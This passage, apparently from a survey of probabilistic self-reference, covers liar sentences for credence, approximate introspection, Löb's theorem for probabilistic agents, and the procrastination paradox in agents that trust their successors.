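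Betting arguments have a similar problem. A bookie who knows the agent's credence in G can always profit. If the credence is 0.3, G is false, and the bookie sells the agent a worthless ticket for 30 cents. If it is 0.2, G is true, and the bookie buys a ticket worth a dollar from the agent for 20 cents. Since the agent loses money whatever its credence, the losses are a poor reason to prefer incoherent credences, and Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent in this situation shouldn't bet at its credences.

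### Giving up single values

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth handles the ordinary liar paradox by assigning truth values to sentences in stages and leaving some sentences, including the liar, without a truth value. Campbell-Moore extends the theory to probability. Her construction starts from a set of worlds, each with a probability measure over the whole set, much as in a type space.

At the start, no sentence is settled as true or false at any world. The first step settles the sentences that mention neither truth nor probability. After that, "the probability of φ is at least r" becomes true once the worlds where φ is already true have total weight at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have total weight more than 1 − r. Until one of these happens, it stays unsettled.

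Suppose there are three worlds of equal weight, and φ is true at one, false at another and still open at the third. The claim that φ's probability is at least 0.3 is now true, since the world where φ is true already has weight 1/3. The claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, because φ's probability would be only 2/3 even if φ became true at the third world. The claim that it is at least 0.5 stays open. So at this stage φ's probability is a range from 1/3 to 2/3 instead of a single number. Later steps can add verdicts but never reverse them, so the process reaches a point where another step would change nothing.

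In the 30% liar, G is the sentence "it is not the case that G's probability is at least 0.3". We can settle G as true only if the worlds where G is already false have a total weight above 0.7. We can settle it as false only if the worlds where G is already true have a total weight of at least 0.3. At the start there are no worlds of either kind, so the first step leaves G open, as does every later step. G's probability is the whole range from 0 to 1. The usual reasoning from "suppose G is true" can't begin, because each verdict on G would need an earlier one.

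Ordinary sentences still get single values. In the urn example, one step settles the colour of the ball, the next settles that the probability of blue is 1/2, and the one after that settles that the agent is certain of this.

Some of the laws of probability must be given up. "G or not G" is a tautology, but neither half is ever settled, so the whole sentence stays unsettled too and doesn't get probability 1. Campbell-Moore also develops a version that avoids this by representing the agent's opinion as a set of probability functions, each of which obeys the usual laws. A set can be stable even if none of its members is. A probability of 0 for G leads to 1, and 1 leads back to 0, so a set with one function of each kind reproduces itself. Campbell-Moore considers this a new argument for imprecise probabilities, which philosophers usually defend by arguing that evidence can be too vague to support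 an exact number.

### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore closes the gaps in the final theory by counting every claim of the form "φ is true" or "the probability of φ is at least r" as false if the process never settled it. The result is an ordinary classical model. In this model, the claim that G's probability is at least 0.3 is false, so G itself holds.

This conflicts with introspection as we have stated it so far, which says that if G's probability is not at least 0.3, the agent is certain that it is not. In the final model, G's probability is not at least 0.3, but the agent isn't certain of this, because the process left that claim open at every world.

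Campbell-Moore therefore adds "true" to the formal language as a predicate. Under the restated principle, if "G's probability is not at least 0.3" is true, the agent is certain of it. Because the process never settled the quoted sentence, the predicate does not apply to it in the final model, and the principle does not require the agent to be certain of it. She proves that the positive and negative forms of the restated principle hold for all sentences, provided that the agent at each world is certain of its own measure.

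Her justification is that the restated principle depends only on the worlds and their measures, whereas the original also depends on a mismatch between what the process settled and what the final step filled in. A critic can reply that exactness is still lost. In the final model, the agent's probability for G is not at least 0.3, but the agent is not certain of this. The restated principle is exact about every claim that the process settles, but it does not cover the liar.

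Caie uses a similar construction but keeps the gaps. He proves that an agent described in this way can satisfy exact introspection along with his versions of two laws of probability. The first is that a consequence of φ is at least as probable as φ, and the second is that the probabilities of φ and not-φ sum to 1. Both sides of the introspection principle are unsettled for the liar, so they agree. The law that every statement is either true or false fails for statements about the agent's own mind, so there is no settled answer to whether the agent's credence in the liar is above the threshold.

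Caie's claim that classical logic fails for statements about belief is surprising, but he argues for it only conditionally. Some philosophers already give up classical logic for statements about truth because of the ordinary liar paradox. Caie thinks they should do the same for statements about belief, since they can then keep every other plausible principle. They can't say that an agent should simply reject a liar sentence, because an agent that definitely has low credence in it faces the paradox again. Someone who keeps classical logic for statements about truth doesn't have this reason to give it up for statements about belief.

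### Revising forever

The revision theory of probability keeps classical logic and single-valued probabilities but gives up the idea that one assignment of probabilities is correct. Hannes Leitgeb began this work in 2012, and Campbell-Moore has developed it further, partly with him and Leon Horsten. Each stage of a revision sequence has its own interpretation of the agent's probabilities, and the sentences true under that interpretation determine the probabilities at later stages.

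Campbell-Moore considers two ways of doing this. In one, the new probability of a sentence at a world is the weight of the worlds where the sentence has just come out true. If the agent in the urn example starts with a probability of 0 for the 30% liar, G, then G is true at both states, so its next probability is 1. G is then false at both states, so its probability returns to 0 and keeps alternating between the two values.

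The sequence can continue past all the finite stages, but the next stage needs a rule for summing them up. Campbell-Moore uses, among other tools, a Banach limit, which is a generalised average that doesn't change when we drop the first term of a sequence. The Banach limit of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is 1/2. This is a poor result for self-knowledge. At every finite stage G's probability was either 0 or 1, so the claim that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 was always false. An agent that sums up the stages this way gives G probability 1/2 but is certain that its probability for G is not between 0.4 and 0.6.

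The other method, which extends Leitgeb's, sets the probability of a sentence equal to the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true. If we again start at 0, G is true at the starting stage, so its next probability is 1. It is then false, so it has been true at one stage out of two. The first twelve values are:

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 1/3, 2/7, 3/8, 1/3, 3/10, 3/11

Whenever the proportion is below 0.3, G is true at that stage and the proportion rises. Otherwise G is false and the proportion falls. Because the largest possible change shrinks with each stage, the proportion converges to 0.3.

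If the next stage after all the finite ones takes these limits as its probabilities, the agent gives G a probability of 0.3. It also satisfies approximate introspection for G, although the revision theory was not designed to produce this. From some point on, G's probability stays between 0.299 and 0.301, so the proportion of stages at which it lies in that range tends to 1, and the agent becomes certain that it does. The same reasoning covers every sentence whose proportion settles to a limit. But the claim that G's probability is exactly 0.3 is true only occasionally, so the agent doesn't become certain of it.

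### The liar under each approach

| Approach | What it gives up | The agent's view of the 30% liar | What it knows about that view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator language | The sentence itself | None, unless a device recreates the sentence | Not applicable |
| Caie's accuracy standard | Coherence | 0.3 for G and 1 for not-G | The standard can require errors |
| Kripke-style semantics | Single values | Anything from 0 to 1 | Nothing beyond the full range |
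| Revision by proportions | A final assignment | Values that approach 0.3 | Approximately right in the limit |
| Approximate introspection | Exactness | 0.3 | Right to within an infinitesimal |

An agent that has to act on its opinion of the lamp would get little help from a range that includes every probability, and approximate introspection gives it a number instead. But the Kripke-style agent knows exactly how likely it thinks rain is, while the approximate principle allows an infinitesimal error even about rain.

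The Kripke-style semantics also fits better with ordinary arithmetic. Gaifman proposed that the probability of "some number has this property" should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Campbell-Moore observes that the agents of the 2013 draft and the final stage of Leitgeb's construction both violate this condition badly. Each assigns probability 1 to the claim that some number has a particular property, but for every n assigns probability 0 to the claim that one of the numbers up to n has it. Her semantics uses only the ordinary whole numbers, and it satisfies a suitable version of Gaifman's condition whenever the measures on the worlds are countably additive.

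## Can the agent know that its self-knowledge is approximately right?

An agent with approximate introspection can be certain of each of infinitely many claims and still reject the claim that they all hold. For example, take the liar sentence that says its own probability is less than 1. For each n we could write down, the agent accepts that the sentence's probability is above 1 − 1/n, but it rejects the claim that this is true for every n.

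The agent treats approximate introspection similarly. It is certain of every true interval claim about its own probabilities, but it can't assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and always has this kind of self-knowledge.

### Satisfying a principle and believing it

*Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes the explicit claims of a view from what someone would need to believe to agree with them. For example, standard set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But the mathematicians who use it believe it is consistent, and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this.

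Approximate introspection is a condition on outer P, and so far we have stated it only from outside the agent. An agent can meet the condition without believing that it does. To ask what the agent thinks of the principle, we have to write it as a single sentence in the agent's own language:

for all sentences φ and all rationals a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1

This is self-asserted introspection. Every P in it is inner, and the quantifier "for all sentences" is part of the sentence. Since φ, a and b are now variables, the outer quotation marks stand for an arithmetical function that takes the codes of φ, a and b and returns the code of the sentence that places φ's probability between a and b.

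The difference between the two principles came up in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. One reader took a sentence G equivalent to −1 < P('G') < 1 and proved that the agent must give it probability 1. The reader worried that the agent could follow the same proof and conclude that P('G') = 1. Since this refutes G, the agent would be certain of a sentence that it could disprove.

The agent can't follow the proof, because the proof uses the fact that if the agent's probability for G is below 1, the agent is certain that this probability is below 1. That is an instance of self-asserted introspection, and it doesn't follow from anything the agent is certain of. The agent accepts the theory T and all the true interval claims about itself, but these only place particular probabilities in particular intervals. In reply, one of the draft's authors wrote that the general principle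 is true of the agent but that the agent gives it probability 0.

### The impossibility proof

The *Walkthrough* reports the draft's weaker result that an agent with approximate introspection can't be certain of the general principle. A later argument extends this to every positive probability. Let S be the sentence "I am coherent, and self-asserted introspection holds", where "coherent" means that inner P obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to every theorem of T.

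Suppose a coherent agent with approximate introspection gives S a probability q > 0. Choose a rational number p with 1 − q < p < 1, and let G be the liar sentence equivalent to P('G') < p.

1. Take any model of T in which S and G are both true. Since G is true there, P('G') < p.
2. Self-asserted introspection is also true in this model, so P('P('G') < p') = 1.
3. T proves that G is equivalent to P('G') < p, and inner P is coherent in this model, so P('G') = 1. This contradicts line 1, because p is below 1.
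4. So S and G are never true together, and their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Hence P(G) ≤ 1 − q.
5. But approximate introspection forces the agent's probability for a liar sentence to equal its threshold, so P(G) = p, which is above 1 − q. This is a contradiction.

For example, suppose the agent gives S a probability of only 0.1, and we choose a threshold of 0.95. The agent's probability for G then has to be 0.95. But S and G are incompatible, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.05.

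The contradiction requires both principles. Lines 1 to 3 are about what is true inside a model and use the self-asserted principle. Line 5 is about the agent's actual probabilities and uses the outer principle.

Each liar sentence also puts its own limit on the agent's confidence in S. The agent gives the 30% liar probability 0.3, which leaves at most 0.7 for S. A liar with a threshold of 0.95 leaves at most 0.05, and one with a threshold of 0.999 leaves at most 0.001. A liar with a threshold of exactly 1 is enough by itself to force S to probability 0, since the agent gives that liar probability 1.

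### What the agent thinks is wrong with it

The proof shows only that the agent can't give positive probability to both parts of S together. An agent with approximate introspection can still be certain of the part about its own coherence, at least if T is true of the ordinary whole numbers and real numbers.

To see why, recall that the existence proof matches each coherent assignment P with the assignments that are certain of the true interval claims about P. We can also require these assignments to be certain that inner P is coherent. For each P, some assignment meets both requirements, because we can take the ordinary numbers as our model and interpret inner P as P itself, which is coherent. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

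The same method fails for self-asserted introspection. The sentence asserting introspection is true of P only if P already has approximate introspection, and most coherent assignments don't. We can't start with only those that do, because the fixed-point theorem needs a convex set, and an average of two agents with good self-knowledge can have bad self-knowledge. For example, if one agent gives a sentence probability 0.2, the other gives it 0.8, and each knows this approximately, their average gives the sentence probability 0.5 but assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability is close to either 0.2 or 0.8.

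So an agent that is certain of its own coherence must give self-asserted introspection probability 0, which means it is certain that its self-knowledge fails somewhere. It thinks one such failure involves G, the liar with a threshold of 1. The agent is certain that P('G') < 1. Since G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1", and the agent believes that it gives equivalent sentences the same probability, it is also certain that its probability for "P('G') < 1" is below 1.

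The second belief is false, because the agent actually assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". The error is infinitesimal, but self-asserted introspection requires a probability of exactly 1, so the principle fails in every model to which the agent gives weight.

The result also rules out one way an agent might have come to trust itself. The agent would start by giving S a small probability, such as 0.01, and then condition on S, discarding the models where S is false and scaling up the rest. An agent with approximate introspection can't do this because it gives S probability 0. The researchers who found the impossibility proof had hoped to use repeated conditioning of this kind to build agents with increasing self-knowledge.

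### Confident and wrong

An agent can be certain that it has approximate introspection if we don't require that this be true. This claim appeared alongside the impossibility proof, but without a proof of its own. There is a short argument for it when T is true of the ordinary numbers.

The existence proof guarantees an assignment R with approximate introspection. One model consists of the ordinary numbers, with inner P interpreted as R. In this model, "I am coherent" is true because R is coherent, and self-asserted introspection is true because R has approximate introspection. An agent that puts all its weight on this model is coherent and certain of S.

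However, R does not match this agent's own probabilities, which are all 0 or 1. For the 30% liar, R has the value 0.3, so the liar is false in the model and the agent gives it probability 0. But the agent is certain that it gives the liar a probability of exactly 0.3.

The two principles are therefore independent. An agent with approximate introspection is right about itself to within an infinitesimal but can't give any probability to S, whereas the agent built from R is certain of S and wrong about itself by 0.3. So an agent's certainty of self-asserted introspection is poor evidence that it knows its own probabilities.

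### Allowing a fixed margin

According to the *Walkthrough*, the draft concludes that Tarski's theorem is partly an artifact of the infinite precision needed to reason about complete certainty. Self-asserted introspection requires the same precision, because the agent has to believe that it is completely certain of every true interval claim. An obvious response is to allow the agent a margin of error here too. The *Walkthrough* reports that the draft left open whether some weaker principle could be at once useful, true of the agent and believed by it.

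One candidate uses a fixed positive number ε, such as 0.01, in two places:

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε

With ε = 0.01, a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the agent has to believe that if its probability for φ is between 0.6 and 0.8, it is more than 99% sure that this probability is between 0.59 and 0.81.

The impossibility proof fails for this version. Suppose that P('G') < 0.95 in some model, where G is the liar sentence with that threshold. The weaker principle implies only that the agent is more than 99% sure that P('G') < 0.96. That claim isn't equivalent to G, so line 3 of the proof no longer follows.

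An agent with approximate introspection is already certain of the weaker principle for any particular φ, a and b. Suppose it gave positive probability to an exception to the example above, in which P('φ') is between 0.6 and 0.8 but the agent is at most 99% sure that P('φ') is between 0.59 and 0.81.

- Since the agent gives positive probability to P('φ') being between 0.6 and 0.8, the companion principle implies that its actual probability for φ is from 0.6 to 0.8.
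- That range lies strictly inside the wider interval, so by approximate introspection the agent is certain that P('φ') is between 0.59 and 0.81.
- Its actual probability for this claim is therefore 1. By approximate introspection again, it is certain that its probability for the claim is above 0.99.
- So the agent gives exceptions probability 0, which contradicts the supposition.

The first suggestion of this kind widened the interval but still required the agent to believe that it was completely certain. The argument just given doesn't prove that version, because if the agent's actual probability for a claim is 1, approximate introspection makes it certain that this probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but not that it is exactly 1.

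### From each sentence to every sentence

We wanted the agent to believe a single general statement about all sentences. If it is certain of each instance that we could write down, then by countable additivity it is certain of all of them together, since there are only countably many. But this isn't enough, because the general statement covers more than these instances.

The agent puts all its weight on non-standard models. Some of the extra whole numbers in these models count as codes of sentences, although they don't correspond to any sentence we could write. In these models, "for all sentences φ" covers these non-standard sentences too. Outer P assigns no probabilities to them, so approximate introspection gives us no information about how inner P behaves on them. The weaker principle might therefore hold for every real sentence and fail for a non-standard one.

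It is unclear whether any agent with approximate introspection can be certain of the general statement. The answer depends on ε. If ε is 1, the statement is trivial, because every interval that contains a probability widens to include the whole range from 0 to 1, and any agent that is certain of its own coherence accepts that its probabilities are in that range. One participant in a discussion recalled that Christiano had a proof that the general statement is impossible for small values of ε, but couldn't remember the details. Someone suggested in reply that the proof would use a liar sentence built from "a Lipschitz function without an approximate fixed point".

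A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how much it can magnify changes in its input. It has no approximate fixed point if it moves every input by at least some fixed positive distance. No Lipschitz function from finite lists of probabilities of a given length to themselves does this, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that every continuous function of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged. For infinite lists, some Lipschitz functions have no approximate fixed point.

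For example, consider infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that tend to 0. Define a function that doubles every number in a list, caps the results at 1, and then puts a 1 at the front:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) becomes (1, min(1, 2x₁), min(1, 2x₂), …)

Changing every number in the input by at most 0.01 changes every number in the output by at most 0.02, so the function is Lipschitz. If a list differs from its output by at most 0.1 in every place, its first number must be at least 0.9. Doubling that and capping it gives 1, so the second number must also be at least 0.9, and so on for every later number. Such a list doesn't tend to 0, so it isn't in this collection. The function therefore moves every list in the collection by more than 0.1 in at least one place.

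Such a function could produce a paradox through an infinite family of liar sentences, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. The function turns the list of the agent's probabilities for these sentences into a list of thresholds, and each φₙ is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below the n-th threshold. As with an ordinary liar, an agent with good self-knowledge should have to give each φₙ a probability close to its threshold. If every probability were within the same small margin of its threshold, the list of probabilities would be an approximate fixed point, which the function doesn't have.

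The doubling function doesn't complete the proof, because the agent's probabilities don't have to tend to 0. The agent could give every φₙ probability 1, and then every threshold would be 1. A proof needs a function that moves every list of probabilities by at least a fixed distance. Some of the liars must then refer to infinitely many of the agent's probabilities, because if each threshold depended continuously on only finitely many, an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem would give a fixed point.

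That may be a difficulty for the proof. The weaker principle makes the agent nearly sure of each of its probabilities, but an agent that is 99% sure of each of infinitely many claims may still be sure that at least one of them is false. The agent may have to be right about infinitely many probabilities at once to know a threshold that depends on all of them.

The person who described the idea in a reply also asked someone to check the argument and write it up, and warned that it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle than the one under discussion. No full proof appears to be public, so the impossibility for small ε is best treated as a conjecture with a plausible proof strategy.

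### Letting the margin vary

Another suggestion was to let ε depend on the sentence φ. The agent could then claim very accurate self-knowledge about ordinary sentences and much less accurate self-knowledge about paradoxical ones.

The doubling function suggests how large the margins might need to be. Suppose each place in the list has its own margin. If the number in one place is at least 0.5, doubling and capping it gives 1, so the next number can fall below 0.5 only if its margin is more than 0.5. The list can therefore tend to 0 only if at least one margin is that large. With such a margin, the agent could learn almost nothing from the weaker principle about its probability for the sentence in question.

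This would be a minor drawback if the large margins applied only to sentences that nobody cares about. But assigning the margins would require a rule, and Campbell-Moore's example of the candidate whose remark accidentally applies to itself suggests that such a rule can't rely on grammar alone. If the agent's language can express the rule, the diagonal lemma also provides sentences that refer to their own margins. The response to the suggestion was that it might work, but that there was no obvious rule for choosing ε.

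## Does approximate self-knowledge let an agent trust itself and its successors?

An agent that hands its work to a successor, whether a new program or the same agent tomorrow, can't check in advance everything the successor will conclude. It needs some general belief about the successor's reasoning, such as that whatever the successor proves is true. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that acts only on proofs can't form this belief about a reasoner as strong as itself. This problem prompted the 2013 draft.

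### Agents that act only on proofs

*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* describes a program that makes its decisions with a deduction engine and could save energy by replacing the engine with one that guesses at random. The program will later have to choose between two boxes, one that contains a nickel and one that kills it. The obvious reason to keep the engine is that if it proves box A is better, then box A is better. But by Löb's theorem, an engine that proves this conditional also proves that box A is better, whatever the boxes contain. The same holds for box B, so an engine that proved both conditionals would prove that each box is better than the other.

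One reader objected that the program doesn't need an opinion about its engine, because it could deduce what would happen if it kept the engine and what would happen if it replaced it, then compare the two. The reply was that saying the engine is useful seems to amount to asserting the same conditional, and that the only way around this seems to be to say that the engine is probably useful.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) formalizes the problem with an agent that has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof, in some theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. If T's theorems are true, the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than its default.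 *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin) proposes a similar rule for programs that rewrite themselves, requiring a proof for every modification.

Now suppose the suggestion is to create a successor with the same design. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its default, the agent also needs to know that what the successor proves is true. If the successor also uses T, the agent needs T to prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the default, then it is." By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it proves that every action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available to the successor.

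The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₇. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven steps, the latest successor uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in the same way.

Fallenstein and Soares find a related problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on. Such a machine can't verify a new version that uses the same theory. It also can't rule out that carrying on would leave it with an inconsistent theory. Because an inconsistent theory proves everything, a machine using one might accept any suggestion, including, by luck, the best one available. The machine therefore can't prove that any change is strictly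 better than carrying on.

These problems come from delegation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent acting on one judgement has to approve only that judgement, but an agent that lets a second agent act has to approve every judgement the second might make. This is easier if the second agent is allowed to think but not act, because the first can then consider its conclusions one at a time.

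### Löb's theorem with errors

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong went through the usual proof of the theorem and identified the step that fails for such agents.

We can say that an agent believes A "to within e" if P('A') ≥ 1 − e. The usual proof relies on three conditions about provability, and each has a counterpart for probability:

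| Condition | For a theory T | For an agent with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If T proves A, then T proves that A is provable | If the agent is certain of A, it is certain that it believes A to within e |
| Positive introspection | T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable | The agent is certain that if it believes A to within e, then it believes, to within c, that it believes A to within e + f |
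| Closure | T proves that if "A implies B" and A are provable, then B is provable | The agent is certain that if it believes "A implies B" to within d and A to within e, then it believes B to within d + e |

The error in necessitation and the errors c and f in positive introspection can be as small as we like, but not zero.

An agent with approximate introspection meets these conditions if it is also certain of its own coherence. Necessitation holds because an agent that gives A probability 1 is certain that its probability for A is above 1 − e. Closure is a law of probability. Positive introspection with errors follows because, as the last section argued, the agent accepts a weakened introspection principle for each particular sentence.

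Suppose the agent is certain that if it believes Q to within 0.1, then Q is true. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would have to be certain of Q. To try to prove this, let L be a sentence equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q". The agent can reason as follows:

1. By necessitation, I believe to within 0.001 that L implies "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q".
2. Suppose that P('L') ≥ 0.951, so that I believe L to within 0.049. By closure, I believe "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q" to within 0.05.
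3. By positive introspection with f = 0.001 and c = 0.05, I believe to within 0.05 that P('L') ≥ 0.95.
4. By closure again, I believe Q to within 0.1. So Q is true.
5. Therefore, if P('L') ≥ 0.951, then Q is true.

The usual proof would now conclude that L is true, apply necessitation to L and derive Q. But L is equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q", and line 5 doesn't cover values of P('L') from 0.95 up to 0.951. This gap has width f, the error that positive introspection added in line 3, so any f above zero stops the proof here.

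The gap matters because L's probability can be inside it. If Q is a contradiction, then L is equivalent to P('L') < 0.95, which is a probabilistic liar sentence. An agent with approximate introspection gives L a probability of exactly 0.95. It is certain that P('L') is below 0.951, so it accepts line 5, but it isn't certain of L.

This shows that the usual proof fails, but another might work, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0=1. The agent is certain that F is false, so by necessitation it is certain that P('not F') ≥ 0.99. If it also knows that the probabilities of F and its negation sum to 1, it is certain that P('F') ≤ 0.01, and so that it doesn't believe F to within 0.1. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the agent is certain of "if I believe F to within 0.1, then F". Löb's theorem would then make the agent certain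 of 0=1, but a coherent agent assigns probability 0 to 0=1. The same argument works for any error below 1 in place of 0.1.

A theory can't apply this reasoning to its own proofs. Proving 0≠1 doesn't rule out also proving 0=1, since an inconsistent theory proves both. Probabilities are different because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1.

Error-free introspection therefore conflicts with knowing that probabilities sum to 1. If f could be zero, the proof of Löb's theorem would work, and the counterexample would then make the agent certain of 0=1. This only requires f to be zero, and c can be quite large. For example, suppose L is again the liar sentence with a threshold of 0.95, and the agent knows that whenever P('L') ≥ 0.95, it gives the claim "P('L') ≥ 0.95" a probability of at least 0.1. This claim is the negation of L, so the agent would have to give L at most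 0.9, which contradicts P('L') ≥ 0.95. The agent can therefore prove that P('L') < 0.95, which is equivalent to L. By necessitation, it is then also certain that P('L') ≥ 0.95, which is a contradiction. So the agent must be unsure of the exact value of its probability, and doubting whether it has introspected correctly is not enough.

Armstrong left open a weaker form of the theorem, in which A is true whenever the agent is certain that "if P('A') > 0, then A". He didn't consider this a serious problem, because P('A') > 0 is nearly always true. An agent that is certain of its own coherence is a counterexample even to this form. It is certain that it gives 0=1 probability 0, so it is also certain that "if P('0=1') > 0, then 0=1", although 0=1 is false.

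### Dropping introspection altogether

Many logics of knowledge and belief have no error terms to adjust, because an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most widely used of these logics are subject to Löb's theorem once agents can consider self-referential sentences. These include the knowledge logics S4 and S5 and the belief logic KD45. All of them contain necessitation, closure and positive introspection, which are enough to derive the theorem.

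In S5 and S4, whatever the agent knows is true, and by necessitation the agent knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every φ. In KD45, the agent doesn't believe contradictions and believes that it doesn't, but Löb's theorem then implies that it believes one.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In one, an agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. In the other, which is weaker, an agent believes φ only if it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. These axioms still give the agent modest confidence in its beliefs. A stronger axiom, that an agent who believes φ also believes that it knows φ, would bring back positive introspection, because whatever an agent knows it also believes. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms of either logic.

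But the logics still aren't safe for agents that can consider self-referential sentences. Both keep necessitation for knowledge and the rule that what is known is true, and Kaplan and Montague's 1960 argument shows that these conflict even without introspection. Let N be equivalent to "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, N would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know N, which makes N true. This proves N, so by necessitation the agent knows N, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to the logics' axioms for belief alone, since beliefs can be false, but an agent that reasons about its own knowledge needs a further restriction.

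### Trust in one's present beliefs

Armstrong's argument removes an obstacle, but Demski and colleagues note that he didn't prove that any agent trusts its successors. This leaves the question of how much trust approximate introspection provides by itself.

Approximate self-knowledge gives an agent a kind of self-trust. For every φ, an agent with approximate introspection assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to "if I am at least 90% sure of φ, then φ". If its probability for φ is below 0.9, it is certain that the "if" part is false, and therefore certain of the whole conditional. If its probability for φ is 0.9 or more, the conditional is at least as probable as φ. The agent does not have to weaken its theory to accept these claims about itself.

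But an agent can have this kind of trust without being reliable. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the moon being hollow, it also assigns at least 0.95 to "if I am at least 90% sure that the moon is hollow, then it is". This shows only that its opinion of its beliefs agrees with those beliefs.

*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* considers a more demanding condition, that the agent believe it is well calibrated. This amounts to the deference rule, which requires the agent to assign A probability p, given that its probability for A is p. The post suggests that Löb's theorem rules this out, and asks whether the agent could satisfy the condition if p were allowed an error of 0.01.

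The 30% liar G shows that this margin applies to the wrong quantity. An agent with approximate introspection may give positive probability to the claim that P('G') is exactly 0.3. But G is false whenever that claim is true, so given the claim, the agent's probability for G is 0, which is outside the required range of 0.29 to 0.31. The condition works better if we apply the margin to the value the agent attributes to itself. The agent is certain that P('G') is between 0.29 and 0.31, and it gives G a probability of 0.3, which is within that range. According to *Logical Induction*, logical inductors trust their future beliefs with a similar qualification about exact values.

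Approximate introspection concerns only the agent's present probabilities, so it doesn't cover a successor that has learned more or thought for longer. The simplest case is a successor with exactly the same probabilities. The agent then knows the successor's beliefs as well as it knows its own and can trust them without moving to a weaker theory, but even this trust can have very bad results.

### The task that never gets done

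Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some point. The agent can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so the button never gets pressed.

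An agent that relies on ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its later selves reason correctly, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They report that the system in the 2013 draft does bring the paradox back, in almost the same form as in systems based on proofs, and cite Fallenstein's 2014 technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

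A short argument shows how approximate introspection permits the failure. For each step n = 0, 1, 2, ..., Eₙ is the claim that the agent presses the button after step n. At step n, the agent presses the button if its probability for Eₙ is below 0.9 and waits otherwise. It uses the same probability function at every step. The diagonal lemma lets us write this rule in the agent's language, even though the rule for each step refers to what the same rule does later.

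1. Suppose that P(Eₙ) < 0.9.
2. A press after step n+1 is also a press after step n, so P(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.9.
3. By approximate introspection, the agent is certain that P('Eₙ₊₁') < 0.9. It is therefore certain that it presses the button at step n+1.
4. Step n+1 comes after step n, so P(Eₙ) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

So P(Eₙ) is at least 0.9 for every n, and the agent never presses the button, even though at every step it is at least 90% sure that it will press it later. Requiring more confidence doesn't help, because even if the agent waited only when it was certain of a later press, the same argument would make it certain at every step.

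Line 3 relies on the agent's accurate self-knowledge. An agent that knew less about itself could doubt that its later selves would press the button, and so press it now.

Some agents with approximate introspection are certain of Eₙ for every ordinary n. The existence proof still works when we use only assignments that give every Eₙ probability 1, because any finite number of interval claims leaves the agent free to press the button at some late enough step. The resulting agent is certain that it will press the button eventually, but for each ordinary step it is also certain that it won't press the button then. In the models it believes in, the press happens at a non-standard step, which comes after every ordinary one.

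The same thing happens when each theory in an infinite series proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if the theories in such a series extend Peano arithmetic, all of them have only non-standard models, so even if they are consistent, they are false of the ordinary numbers.

The procrastination paradox also arises for agents that consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an infinite line of agents, each of which may leave a button alone if a later agent is certain to press it. The oracle can consistently answer that some agent will press the button even though none does, because its answer about each agent depends on its answer about the next.

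### Deadlines, discounting and safer kinds of trust

One objection to the paradox is that nobody can put off a task infinitely often. The problem disappears if there is a final step. If the last chance to press the button is at step 100, the agent knows at that step that it can't press later, so it assigns probability 0 to a later press and presses the button.

Another solution is to make the agent care about delay. If pressing the button at each step is worth 1% less than pressing it at the step before, waiting can never be as good as pressing now. But this doesn't fit every goal. Someone who wants a civilisation to last forever, for example, may not think there is a date after which its survival hardly matters. Defenders of the paradox also point out that a human would see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, even with infinitely many steps available, and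 a theory of good reasoning should explain why.

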